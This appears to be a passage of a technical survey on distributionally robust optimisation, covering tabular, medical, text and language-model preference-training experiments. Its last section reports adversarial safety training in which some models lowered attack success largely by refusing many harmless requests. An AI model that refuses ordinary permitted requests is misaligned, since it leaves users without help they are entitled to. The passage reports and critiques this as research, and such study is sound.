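ALSO's objective differs from group DRO's when groups have unequal sizes. ALSO multiplies each group's weight by the group's total loss, up to a constant, so that equal weights reproduce ERM. If one group has 90 examples with a loss of 1 each and another has 10 with a loss of 5 each, the totals are 90 and 50, so ALSO's adversary gives more weight to the larger group. Group DRO would give more weight to the smaller group, because its average loss is higher.

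The main numerical comparison avoids this issue by giving every example its own weight. It uses 14 tabular data sets, many with skewed targets, class imbalance or a shift between training and test data, and averages 15 runs on each. The baselines are AdamW (Adam with a modified penalty on the parameters), fixed weights and four robust methods, including DRAGO and the minibatch method of Levy and colleagues.

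ALSO had the best mean result on 11 of the 14 data sets, but many of the margins were small. On a weather data set, the typical prediction error fell from 1.521 with AdamW to 1.493 with ALSO, and on California house prices it fell from 0.460 to 0.450. On the largest data set, with 723,412 training examples, it fell only from 0.7442 to 0.7437. The older minibatch method beat AdamW on seven data sets, lost on six and tied on one. DRAGO did much worse than AdamW on several data sets, despite its strong guarantee for convex problems. These results measure performance on the whole test set, so they don't show whether ALSO reduced rare, severe errors.

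A separate test split CIFAR-10 into two classes and removed examples from one until the other was up to 50 times as large. ALSO outperformed all the baselines, most clearly at ratios of 30 or more. But its reference weighting already corrected for the class sizes, and the paper reports that this improved the results significantly, so the gain did not come from the adversary alone.

ALSO adds two settings to those of AdamW, the learning rate for the weights and λ. The search covered a hundredfold range for the learning rate and a thousandfold range for λ, usually with 100 trials per tabular data set. The paper reports that performance is stable over a wide range of both settings and that the extra computation is insignificant.

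### Var-DRO, a separate budget for each example

A single radius lets one very difficult example take most of the extra weight. *Adaptive Sample-Level Framework Motivated by Distributionally Robust Optimization with Variance-Based Radius Assignment* (Sravon, Mazumder and Ibrahim, 2025) proposes Var-DRO, which limits each example's weight separately. Var-DRO keeps a running estimate of how much each example's loss fluctuates during training, whereas the loss variance in the earlier sections measures how losses differ between examples under one fixed model.

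An example with a budget of B may have a relative weight between e^(−B) and e^B. The algorithm starts every example in the batch at its lower limit, then gives the remaining weight to the examples with the highest losses. If all four examples have a budget of 0.693, the limits are 0.5 and 2. The loss of 6 gets a weight of 2, one loss of 1 gets a weight of 1, and the other two examples keep 0.5, which makes the objective 3.375. Training starts with small budgets because the early estimates of fluctuation are unreliable, then steadily raises the maximum.

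The budget depends on how much the loss fluctuates, not on its size, so the method may give too little weight to persistent failures. If the loss of 6 never changes, the example's budget is close to the minimum and its weight stays near 1, about the same as under ERM. This helps if the example is mislabelled, but not if it is a rare valid case that the model consistently gets wrong.

Sravon and colleagues compared Var-DRO with ERM and a single-radius KL method. The table gives accuracy in percent. The corrupted images have added noise, blur, snow and similar distortions.

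| Test | ERM | KL, single radius | Var-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean images | 88.5 | 86.7 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 57.4 | 54.6 | 59.3 |
| Waterbirds, all groups together | 82.0 | 83.5 | 83.9 |

In a preliminary test that mixed 70 percent standard images with 30 percent outliers, accuracy after 30 passes was 36.8 percent for ERM, 39.6 percent for the KL method and 45.2 percent for Var-DRO.

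These results are weak evidence, because each is a single figure with no margin of error. The Waterbirds figure is also for overall accuracy, which is the wrong measure of robustness. Sravon and colleagues suggest that a gain in overall accuracy often reflects a gain in the worst group, but the two can move in opposite directions. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with early stopping on Waterbirds, ERM had slightly higher average accuracy than group DRO but far lower worst-group accuracy.

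### Learning the radius from validation data

Other recent work tries to choose the radius automatically. *Per-Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Per-GDRO) with Learnable Ambiguity Set Sizes* combines an adversary that reweights groups with one that alters the data inside each group, and searches for suitable sizes for both uncertainty sets. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) trains the model at one level and uses a validation set to adjust the robustness settings at another. This could replace much of the manual search, but the settings depend on which failures the validation set contains, so poor performance on a rare group has no influence if that group is missing from the set.

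## Results on prediction tasks where rare errors matter

A robust objective is meant to reduce errors on hard cases without causing too many elsewhere. To show that it does, an experiment must report both the average result and the result on the hard cases, and compare them with those of a well-tuned ERM model. It also needs a comparison with a model trained with more weight on a known class or group, because that might produce the same gain. The theory explains a gain only if the uncertainty set includes the test distribution, and few experiments meet all of these conditions.

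### A rare class of protein sequences

Duchi and Namkoong tested the chi-square objective on 6,590 short protein sequences. The task is to predict whether HIV-1 will cut a sequence at its centre, which happens in 1,360 cases (20.6 percent). They trained logistic classifiers on 50,960 features and limited the sum of the parameters' absolute values (an L1 constraint). The table shows averages over 50 random splits, each with 90 percent of the data for training and 10 percent for testing.

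| ρ | Radius r | Average logistic loss | Overall error, % | Rare-class error, % | Common-class error, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0 | 0.171 | 6.39 | 18.79 | 3.17 |
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.176 | 5.92 | 17.04 | 3.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.194 | 5.92 | 16.33 | 3.20 |
| 10,000 | 1.69 | 0.303 | 5.67 | 14.65 | 3.32 |

Each test set has 659 sequences, about 136 of them from the rare class. At ρ = 10,000, the robust classifier makes between five and six fewer errors on the rare class than ERM and about one more on the common class. Duchi and Namkoong call that increase insignificant.

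The paper could not explain why errors fell while the average logistic loss rose. A likely reason is that this loss also depends on how confident the model is about examples it already gets right, and robust training gives those examples little weight. ERM's average loss of 0.171 corresponds to a typical probability of 84 percent on the correct answer, and the robust classifier's loss of 0.303 corresponds to 74 percent. The robust classifier is less confident overall, but it puts fewer examples on the wrong side of 50 percent. Someone who needs accurate probabilities might therefore prefer ERM here.

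Setting ρ = 10,000 adds about 141 standard errors to the average loss, far too many to be an allowance for sampling error. The radius of 1.69 protects subgroups that make up at least 23 percent of the data. The rare class makes up 20.6 percent, so a distribution containing only that class lies just outside the uncertainty set, but the set includes a shift that raises the class's share to about 95 percent. The experiment did not test any such shift because the training and test sequences came from the same distribution.

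Duchi and Namkoong compared their method with several constraints on the size of the parameters, but not with class weights. Moving the decision threshold cannot explain the whole gain, because it lowers the error on one class by raising it on the other. On the training data, the error fell on both classes, from 17.32 to 7.18 percent on the rare class and from 2.45 to 1.15 percent on the common class. However, the robust classifier did better than L1-constrained ERM only when ERM's constraint was not loose, so some of the gain may come from the constraint preventing ERM from fitting the data as closely.

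### Economics articles in the Reuters corpus

The second data set is much larger, with 804,414 news articles in four overlapping categories. Duchi and Namkoong trained one classifier per category on a tenth of the articles, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for each tenth. Economics is the rarest category, at 15 percent of articles. Recall is the percentage of a category's articles that the classifier finds, and precision is the percentage of the articles it selects that belong to the category.

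| ρ | Radius r | Economics recall | Economics precision | Overall recall | Overall precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0 | 67.6 | 89.0 | 91.0 | 92.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 70.4 | 87.8 | 91.7 | 93.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 72.4 | 87.6 | 92.4 | 93.5 |
| 100,000 | 1.24 | 76.8 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 94.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.4 | 79.7 | 74.8 | 93.1 | 91.2 |

For every 1,000 Economics articles, raising ρ from 0 to 100,000 yields 92 more correct detections and about 36 more false alarms. Raising it further to 1,000,000 yields only 29 more correct detections and about 149 more false alarms. At ρ = 100,000, the uncertainty set includes only subgroups of at least 29 percent, which excludes Economics. At ρ = 1,000,000, it includes Economics but also every other subgroup of at least 4 percent, whatever its articles have in common, and overall precision falls below ERM's.

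Lowering the ERM classifier's threshold would also have raised recall on Economics and probably lowered precision, but Duchi and Namkoong do not report that comparison. For Corporate, the largest category, recall rose from 90.3 to 92.7 percent and precision from 93.6 to 94.2 percent at ρ = 100,000. A lower threshold would not normally raise both, so the robust objective seems to have improved the classifier itself.

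### Typed digits and the hardest ImageNet classes

Levy and colleagues used a stronger baseline in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They tuned ERM's penalty on parameter size twice, once for the lowest loss on the hard cases and once for the highest accuracy on them. On the mixture of handwritten and typed digits described earlier, they measured results separately for each combination of digit and source, and the typed 9 was usually the worst. The network that supplied the image features had been trained only on handwritten digits.

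The robust objectives reduced loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5 to 27 percent compared with ERM, but accuracy on that subgroup improved only a little. Average loss was slightly worse, and average accuracy did not visibly change. Levy and colleagues connect the small accuracy gain to Hu and colleagues' result that robustness makes no difference when the loss only counts errors. The classifiers labelled nearly every training digit correctly, so training mostly changed the confidence of their predictions.

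On ImageNet, the robust objectives reduced the loss on the ten worst classes by between 5 and 10 percent and raised accuracy on them by about 4 points. The average loss rose by up to 10 percent, and average accuracy fell by about 1 point. The test set has 50 images in each of 1,000 classes. If the ten worst classes are the same with and without the robust objective, the robust classifier gets about 20 more images right in those classes and about 520 more wrong in the others. Using it makes sense only if errors in the worst classes matter far more than errors in the others.

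The subgroup guarantee doesn't explain the improvement on typed digits, because typed images make up only 1 percent of the training data and typed 9s about 0.1 percent. The guarantee covers subgroups that make up at least a third of the data under the chi-square constraint with r = 1, and at least 2 percent under CVaR with α = 0.02. But both objectives also account for distributions in which typed images are more common, up to about 15 percent of the data under the chi-square constraint and about half under CVaR. A robust objective can therefore help a subgroup that is too small for the guarantee to cover if that subgroup has unusually high losses.

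Levy and colleagues used validation data with subgroup labels to choose the size of the uncertainty set. They expect methods that directly target known subgroups to do better than theirs, which doesn't need subgroup labels in the training data. They did not test this, so the experiments show an advantage over tuned ERM but not over group weights.

### When badly served users leave

A model's errors can also change the data the next model is trained on. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies services that retrain on their current users. If people who get poor results leave, the next model has fewer examples from people like them and may serve the similar users who remain even worse.

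In one example, a service predicts a single value θ for two groups of users, whose true values are −1 and 1, and the loss is the squared error. In every round, a fraction e^(−loss) of each group stays, and equal numbers of new users join the two groups. If the groups are the same size, ERM sets θ to 0, which gives both the same loss. But if one group becomes slightly larger, θ moves towards its value, so its loss falls and more of its members stay. The difference in size then grows by about 10 percent per round.

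The chi-square objective prevents this drift for moderate imbalances. With r = 0.1, the robust guess stays at exactly 0 as long as the smaller group has at least about 30 percent of the users, because the adversary can then reweight the users so that the two groups count equally.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classification task in which two groups start with equal numbers of users and similar accuracy. With ERM, accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. With the robust objective, it stayed at about 80 percent. They chose the uncertainty set to protect a group making up 20 percent of users, for which r = 2 would have been enough in the convention used here. Their formula gives r = 16, which protects groups as small as 3 percent. This may partly explain why the method still reached 75 percent accuracy on a group that made up only 1 percent of users.

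Hashimoto and colleagues tested a simple autocomplete system with human users. They trained ERM and robust models on five different mixtures of African-American English and what the paper calls Standard-American English, using a corpus of 366,361 tweets. They collected feedback from 1,000 crowd workers, each of whom used one model to retype ten tweets in one dialect. For the minority dialect, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share of workers who would keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for the majority dialect.

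The growth and decline of the user groups are simulated from real satisfaction ratings. The workers retyped tweets that the researchers assigned, so they did not necessarily speak the dialect. ERM was the only baseline, which is understandable because the method is for services that don't know which group a user belongs to. Hashimoto and colleagues call their approach unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have historically suffered discrimination.

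### Heart scans

Medical data sets often record a patient's sex, ethnicity or hospital, so simple group weighting is an option. In *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025) compared this weighting with group DRO for networks that outline parts of the heart in magnetic resonance images. They deliberately made the training data uneven, with 4,221 White subjects and 15 Black subjects.

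The table gives the median Dice score on test subjects from the same source. The score measures the overlap between the network's outline and an expert's, and 1 is a perfect match. In the rows with cropping, one network locates the heart and a second outlines it in the cropped image.

| Training | White subjects | Black subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.896 | 0.846 |
| Reweighting | 0.891 | 0.831 |
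| Group DRO | 0.893 | 0.865 |
| Oversampling | 0.894 | 0.891 |
| Group DRO and oversampling | 0.889 | 0.881 |
| Cropping | 0.959 | 0.937 |
| Cropping and group DRO | 0.955 | 0.943 |
| Cropping and oversampling | 0.958 | 0.941 |

Without cropping, oversampling nearly closed the gap, while group DRO closed less than half of it. Oversampling draws the 15 Black subjects often enough to fill half of every batch. The comparison is not entirely fair to group DRO. The other methods used a loss that includes the Dice score, but Lee and colleagues trained group DRO on cross-entropy alone because the Dice score is not an average over subjects. They acknowledge that this may have affected the results.

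Reweighting surprisingly made things worse, even though it gives the two groups the same total weight as oversampling does. Lee and colleagues suggest that it puts too little emphasis on the White majority, but oversampling should do the same. Gradient noise may be a better explanation, because two methods with the same average objective can produce very different networks if one has much noisier gradients. Under reweighting, only about one random draw in 282 is a Black subject, whose weight is 0.9965, while each White subject has a weight of 0.0035. Most steps therefore change the network very little, and an occasional step depends almost entirely on one person.

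Cropping the images helped more than any change to the weights. Lee and colleagues tried it because their earlier work had traced much of the bias to differences outside the heart. After cropping had removed most of that area, adding group DRO raised the score for Black subjects by only 0.006 and lowered it for White subjects by 0.004.

Some of the networks were also tested on 84 patients at a London hospital. The baseline scored 0.886 for White patients and 0.879 for Black patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. Oversampling lowered the scores to 0.885 and 0.872. The test did not include group DRO, whose uncertainty set would not have covered a new hospital because it allows changes in the proportions of the groups but not in the images within them.

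Other clinical changes fit group DRO better. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by which combination of tests they have had, and notes that the proportions of these groups may change as clinical practice evolves. Group DRO covers every such change, provided that the patients within each group stay similar.

### Chest scans

Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, report a more favourable result for group DRO. They trained a network to detect COVID-19 in 1,222 chest scans from four hospitals and treated each hospital as a group. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the two diagnoses and the four hospitals. Cross-entropy with class weights scored 0.804, and plain group DRO scored 0.817. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples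 the network already classifies confidently, scored 0.827. Group DRO with a KL penalty on the group weights scored highest, at 0.835.

These differences are small for the amount of data. The advantage of 0.008 over focal loss comes to about three scans out of 308. One hospital's validation data contain no COVID-19 cases, so its F1 score for COVID-19 is zero and its average cannot exceed 0.5. All four methods score about 0.48 or 0.49 there, far lower than at the other hospitals, but these scores correspond to only two or three false alarms among 45 scans.

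The gain from the KL penalty is also doubtful. In Johnny and colleagues' formulas, the group weights depend only on the losses, and the penalty depends only on the group weights, so the penalty affects neither the weights nor the network's gradient. If their code follows these formulas, changing the penalty strength does not change the training method, and any differences in results come from chance.

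The second task fits this explanation. It covers four diagnoses, with scans grouped by diagnosis and sex, and the smallest group has five training scans. Across five penalty strengths, including zero, the overall score varied between 0.759 and 0.815 with no clear trend. Class weights scored 0.765 and focal loss 0.777, both within that range. For the smallest group, the F1 score varied between 0.32 and 0.64. Repeated runs with different random seeds would be needed to show any advantage of the penalty over simple reweighting.

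### Toxic comments

Moderation systems must catch abuse without flagging harmless comments, including comments about minorities. Researchers often study this problem with the CivilComments data. In the DORO experiments described earlier, CVaR and the chi-square objective came within about a point of ERM's worst-group accuracy on these data. The robust objectives made a clear difference only after DORO discarded the examples with the highest losses, and even then the best result was 68.0 percent.

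*Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) reports a similarly small effect from using DRO to combine the predictions of several fixed models. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 57.7 ± 0.8 percent when the weight given to each model was chosen by DRO and 56.8 ± 0.8 percent when it was chosen by ERM. The adversary in this form of DRO can change only the proportions of toxic and harmless comments. The CivilComments groups also depend on which identities a comment mentions, so the adversary generally cannot produce a shift towards the worst group.

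They also propose an alternative to choosing a radius. The user sets a target τ for the average loss, somewhat above its current value. The method then minimises the model's fragility, which is the smallest κ for which

loss under any class proportions ≤ τ + κ × KL divergence

If four equally common classes have losses of 0, 1, 1 and 6, a target of τ = 3.615 gives κ = 2, because κ is 1/t and exponential tilting with t = 0.5 gave an objective of 3.615. For targets just above the mean, κ is approximately the variance divided by twice the difference between τ and the mean. The method is therefore another way to penalise uneven losses, though here each loss is the average for a whole class. Cetinkaya and colleagues report that it outperformed group DRO and other robust baselines on four text data sets.

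Better ordinary training may matter more than any of these choices. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a stronger ERM network raised worst-group accuracy from 63.2 to 69.4 percent on CivilComments and from 41.7 to 75.6 percent on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The CivilComments figure is above DORO's best result, although the two experiments used different setups.

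### Comparisons with a stronger baseline

*Contextures* (2025) describes a large study in which reweighting did no better than ERM on most real data sets. The researchers who ran it argued that reweighting had looked better in earlier work only because ERM had not been tuned enough.

The results of Sagawa and colleagues show that group DRO's measured advantage over ERM can depend heavily on how ERM is trained. With early stopping on Waterbirds, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 79 percentage points higher than ERM's. ERM did far better with standard training, so the difference between the best version of each is 26 points. The same comparison gives 47 points on CelebA and about 12 on MultiNLI. Group DRO has a clear advantage on these benchmarks, where the researchers knew the groups and defined them to expose a misleading pattern in the data.

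Simpler methods can use the same group labels. According to To and colleagues, earlier studies found that balancing the data or sampling the groups equally can match the best methods on most benchmarks. Other studies trained a network with ERM, then retrained only its last layer on a small balanced data set, and also got state-of-the-art results on many image and text benchmarks. ERM seems to learn features that work for rare groups even when the last layer uses them poorly.

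To and colleagues build on this with a method that doesn't need group labels. They keep the ERM features and replace the last layer with several classifiers, each trained on a different random sample with balanced classes. A penalty discourages the classifiers from relying on the same features, so that some may still work for a group on which others fail. On nine data sets, the combined classifiers often had higher worst-group accuracy than the best earlier methods, although they weren't trained with a robust objective. The paper mentions autonomous driving as a field where failing on a group could be catastrophic, but none of the nine data sets comes from driving.

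A better starting model can also make up for missing group labels when the training objective is robust. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts models pretrained on general tabular data. Averaged over five benchmarks and three random seeds, the adapted models' worst-group accuracy was 72.57 percent with estimated groups and 73.66 percent with true groups, compared with 71.79 percent for Group DRO with true groups. Both the starting model and the training method differ from those of Group DRO, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the robust objective.

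Most of these benchmarks test a shift that group DRO covers exactly, because worst-group accuracy is the accuracy when all the weight is on one known group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests changes within a group. In one experiment, the smallest Waterbirds group had a different mix of bird species at test time, and worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most existing methods. The paper's own method, which also allows for changes within each group, largely avoided the drop. A high worst-group score on a standard benchmark therefore does not show that a model will perform well on new kinds of cases within the same group.

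## Variance and worst-case objectives in language-model training

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further so that its answers suit its users. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to write answers with a high average reward without moving too far from where it started. A common algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much one update can change the probability of a token. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. All of these methods optimise an average, which can hide poor results on one requirement or for one group of users. For example, a medical answer may score well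 for tone and clarity but omit the most important warning.

Researchers have applied variance penalties and worst-case objectives to several parts of this process. Depending on the method, the adversary reweights scoring criteria, spans of text, groups of users or training examples, or it changes the prompts or the preference labels.

### Reward criteria

*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) penalises differences between an answer's scores on the criteria a judge uses. It builds on GDPO, which samples several answers to the same prompt and standardises the scores on each criterion to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across those answers. GDPO then averages each answer's standardised scores, so an answer with standardised scores of 2, 2, 2 and −2 on four criteria counts the same as one with a score of 1 on all four.

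RVPO replaces this average in one of two ways. The explicit form is

mean score − β × variance of the scores

and the SoftMin form is

−(1/k) × ln(average of exp(−k × score))

The variance here is between a single answer's scores on different criteria, not between examples. SoftMin is exponential tilting with the signs reversed, so for small k it is approximately the mean minus k/2 times the variance. As k grows, it approaches the lowest score. With k = 1, the uneven answer gets −0.67 and the even one still gets 1.

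Like the raw variance penalty, the explicit form can give high scores negative weights, whereas SoftMin's weights are always positive. Relative to GDPO, the explicit form's weight on a score is 1 − 2β × (score − mean). At β = 1, which Montero and colleagues used for their medical experiments, the uneven answer's three high scores each have a weight of −1, so improving any of them would lower its total. At this β, any score more than 0.5 above the answer's mean has a negative weight. Such scores are probably common, since the standard deviation between criteria was about 0.6 under GDPO.

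The medical experiments trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each training prompt came with 5 to 17 criteria of its own, and another language model judged whether an answer met each one. The table shows scores on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with detailed scoring criteria, averaged over five training runs. "Best" is the highest score among six checkpoints of each run, and "final" is the score at the end.

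| Method | 3B best | 3B final | 7B best | 7B final | 14B best | 14B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score from the judge | 0.167 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 0.179 | 0.064 | 0.213 | 0.035 | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| GDPO | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Lowest score only | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| RVPO, explicit | 0.172 | 0.023 | 0.215 | 0.160 | 0.222 | 0.153 |
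| RVPO, SoftMin | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

At 14 billion parameters, SoftMin's best score is 0.047 above GDPO's but only 0.012 above that of the simplest baseline, which uses a single overall score from the judge. The second gap is smaller than the standard deviation between SoftMin runs (0.017). SoftMin's advantage is clearer at the end of training, because every method got worse after its best checkpoint and SoftMin lost the least at 3 and 14 billion parameters. It would help much less if training could be stopped at the best checkpoint.

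Montero and colleagues chose k and β from single runs of the 7-billion-parameter model, using HealthBench itself. The best scores were 0.207 at k = 0.25, 0.171 at 0.5, 0.194 at 1, 0.225 at 2, 0.241 at 5 and 0.202 at 10. Performance also rose and fell irregularly with β. Some of this variation is due to chance. The schedule they selected, which raises k from 0.5 to 2 during training, finished at 0.204 in the selection run but averaged only 0.152 over five runs.

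The penalty does not depend on what each criterion means. The training data give criteria weights from 1.0 for essential to 0.3 for optional, but standardising a pass-or-fail score cancels any weight applied beforehand, so an essential criterion counts no more than an optional one. Montero and colleagues also tried applying the weights after standardisation. In single runs, GDPO with these weights finished at 0.213, slightly above RVPO's 0.204 and far above the 0.026 of GDPO without them. This comparison with simple weighting is missing for many robust methods, and it deserves repeated runs.

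None of HealthBench's five scoring categories is specifically about safety. With GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.1 percent for communication and 12.3 percent for completeness. In a single-run comparison, RVPO improved completeness, accuracy and awareness of context, but did somewhat worse on communication and following instructions. A second set of experiments trained smaller models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and one for format. RVPO learned the format faster, but its final accuracy was about the same as GDPO's. With 1.5 billion parameters, both reached 71.9 percent.

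### Spans of text

A long answer to a mathematics problem may contain one bad step among many routine ones. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, therefore let the adversary reweight parts of an answer. Their method, DRTO, builds on reinforced token optimisation (RTO), a version of PPO that uses a DPO-trained model to reward individual tokens. Each update works as follows:

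1. Cut every answer into at most eight spans of at least 16 tokens, placing the cuts at tokens to which the model gave a probability below 5 percent. Such tokens often begin a new step of reasoning.
2. Average the PPO loss over each span.
3. Compute a robust objective over all the spans in a batch of 256 answers, giving each answer the same total weight before the adversary acts.

The KL version uses the exact worst-case weights for the batch. The chi-square version is the mean of the span losses plus √0.1 times their standard deviation, which corresponds to r = 0.05 in the convention used here. It does not clip negative weights, which arise only for losses more than 3.16 standard deviations below the mean.

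A high PPO loss means that the text received a lower reward than expected. The loss does not measure how often the model is wrong, so a low value of the robust objective does not bound the error rate on any kind of problem.

The table gives accuracy in percent. Llama3-8B did the mathematics tasks, which are the first five rows, and Qwen3-8B did the three coding tasks.

| Test | RTO | DRTO, chi-square | DRTO, KL |
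|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 73.2 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| The same, with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning | 74.4 | 79.5 | 77.4 |
| The same, in Spanish | 66.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 18.0 | 22.4 | 18.8 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 26.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 |
| HumanEval | 87.8 | 88.4 | 85.4 |
| MBPP | 60.6 | 69.0 | 70.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.8 | 40.0 | 40.5 |

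The gains do not grow with distance from the training data. The chi-square version gained 5.5 points on GSM8K, the mathematics test closest to that data, but only 0.8 on the Spanish version. Plain supervised fine-tuning scored 69.4 on MBPP and 40.5 on LiveCodeBench, so DRTO's gains there mostly reversed losses caused by RTO. Each figure comes from a single training run. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the robust objective, because the listed settings differ in other ways. DRTO collected 512 answers at a time and RTO 256, and DRTO's initial penalty for moving away from the original model was half as strong.

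The chi-square version scored 22.4 percent on MATH-500 with spans and 18.6 percent with whole answers, which gives some support to using spans. Training took about 16 percent longer than with RTO. Jin and colleagues did not measure safety, and they list the lack of formal guarantees against adversarial or worst-case safety failures as a limitation.

### Groups, prompts and preference labels

Preference data can be unrepresentative because some groups of people contributed few comparisons. Group-robust preference optimisation (Ramesh et al., 2024) applies group DRO to this problem by giving more weight to the groups with the highest average DPO loss. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) treats this approach as a special case of a method with three adversaries. The first changes the proportions of the groups, the second slightly alters each prompt's numerical representation, and the third can reverse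 each preference label with probability up to ρ.

The third adversary has a simple effect. DPO computes a margin m for each pair, which grows as training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. Its loss is ln(1 + exp(−m)), so a larger margin is always better. The worst case over label reversals adds a penalty:

ln(1 + exp(−m)) + ρ × max(m, 0)

With ρ = 0.05, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and rises beyond it. Training therefore does not push the model towards certainty about a label that might be wrong.

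Jian and Yang tested the method on preferences built from an emotion data set. The table shows the worst-group accuracy, in percent, of a model with 0.5 billion parameters under each kind of change separately and under all three together. WDPO is an earlier method that uses one Wasserstein set for the whole data distribution.

| Method | Groups change | Prompts change | Preferences change | All change |
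|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| WDPO | 78.9 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| Group adversary only | 76.8 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 76.1 |
| Prompt adversary only | 80.4 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 79.7 |
| Label adversary only | 78.0 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.1 |
| All three adversaries | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 79.9 |

The group adversary barely helped against the shift it was designed for. With a 1-billion-parameter model, worst-group accuracy under that shift was 83.4 percent, the same as for DPO. Most of the improvement came from altering the prompts, even when only the preferences changed, so altering prompts may act as a general form of regularisation. The groups were clusters that an algorithm found in the text, so the experiment does not show how well the method works for real groups of people.

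Jian and Yang trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and tested their general ability. The largest model's instruction-following score rose from 75.4 to as much as 79.6 percent, and most other results changed little. They did not run a direct safety benchmark.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue for an adversary that changes only the labels. One that can reweight the whole data set may emphasise very unlikely prompts or answers, and existing methods often approximate its choices with heuristics. Their method starts from an estimate q of the probability that people prefer the first answer, and places a chi-square limit ρ on changes to it. If the model favours the first answer, the worst case is

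q − √(ρ × q × (1 − q))

or zero if this is negative. With ρ = 0.1, a preference of 80 percent falls to about 67 percent, and one of 99 percent falls only to about 96 percent. The penalty is therefore strongest where people disagree.

This worst case is computed separately for each pair, so batches of any size give unbiased gradients, which removes the small-batch bias described earlier. However, the method gives no extra weight to rare prompts or poorly served users. If a pair has only a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1 and the method reduces to DPO unless the practitioner softens the label first.

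### Answers that the model writes during training

DPO and its robust versions usually learn from a fixed collection of pairs, whereas an online method has the current model write new answers in every round. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026; first released in September 2025) describes an online method in which the model writes two answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. Training then adjusts the probabilities of the two answers to match the difference between their rewards, using squared error as the loss. The method's robust versions minimise the worst case of this loss over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-square set around the current round's data.

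Sahu and Wells trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on one set of prompts and tested them on HH-RLHF, a separate collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows the percentage of test pairs on which training shifted the model towards the answer people preferred.

| Method | 1B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| Online method, not robust | 73.8 | 75.0 |
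| Online method, Wasserstein | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Online method, KL | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| Online method, chi-square | 77.3 | 78.0 |

The robust versions gained 2 to 3.5 points over the non-robust online method, with stated margins of 1 to 1.6 points on each figure. Some of the data concern harmlessness, but the test only compares the probabilities of existing answers, and nobody judged whether the models' own answers were safe.

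The printed chi-square formula multiplies the root-mean-square excess over the threshold by √(2r), but the correct multiplier is √(1 + 2r). When the radius r is below one half, the printed expression decreases without bound as the threshold falls, so it has no minimum. If the code uses the printed formula with a radius above one half, it trains with a smaller uncertainty set than the stated one.

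### Training against harmful outputs

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) targets safety directly. Adversarial training exposes a model to inputs altered to draw out harmful answers and teaches it to respond safely. Existing methods average the loss over these inputs. The paper changes only this step, replacing the average with a KL worst case, which gives more weight to the inputs on which the model still fails.

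They added this reweighting to three existing methods and tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The main measure was how often attacks got a harmful answer to 40 requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The largest gain was on Mistral-7B, where adding the reweighting to one of the three methods cut the average attack success rate from 44.1 to 20.6 percent. Gains were smaller when the original method already worked well. With so few requests, differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

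Some of the apparent safety came from refusing harmless requests. On Zephyr-7B, one version reduced the attack success rate from 22.6 to 12.1 percent, but the score on a test of 40 harmless queries fell from 97.5 to 47.5 percent. On Llama3-8B, another version eliminated successful attacks in the test, but the harmless-query score fell from 100 to 65 percent. Other versions, including the one that did best on Mistral-7B, kept nearly all of their usefulness.

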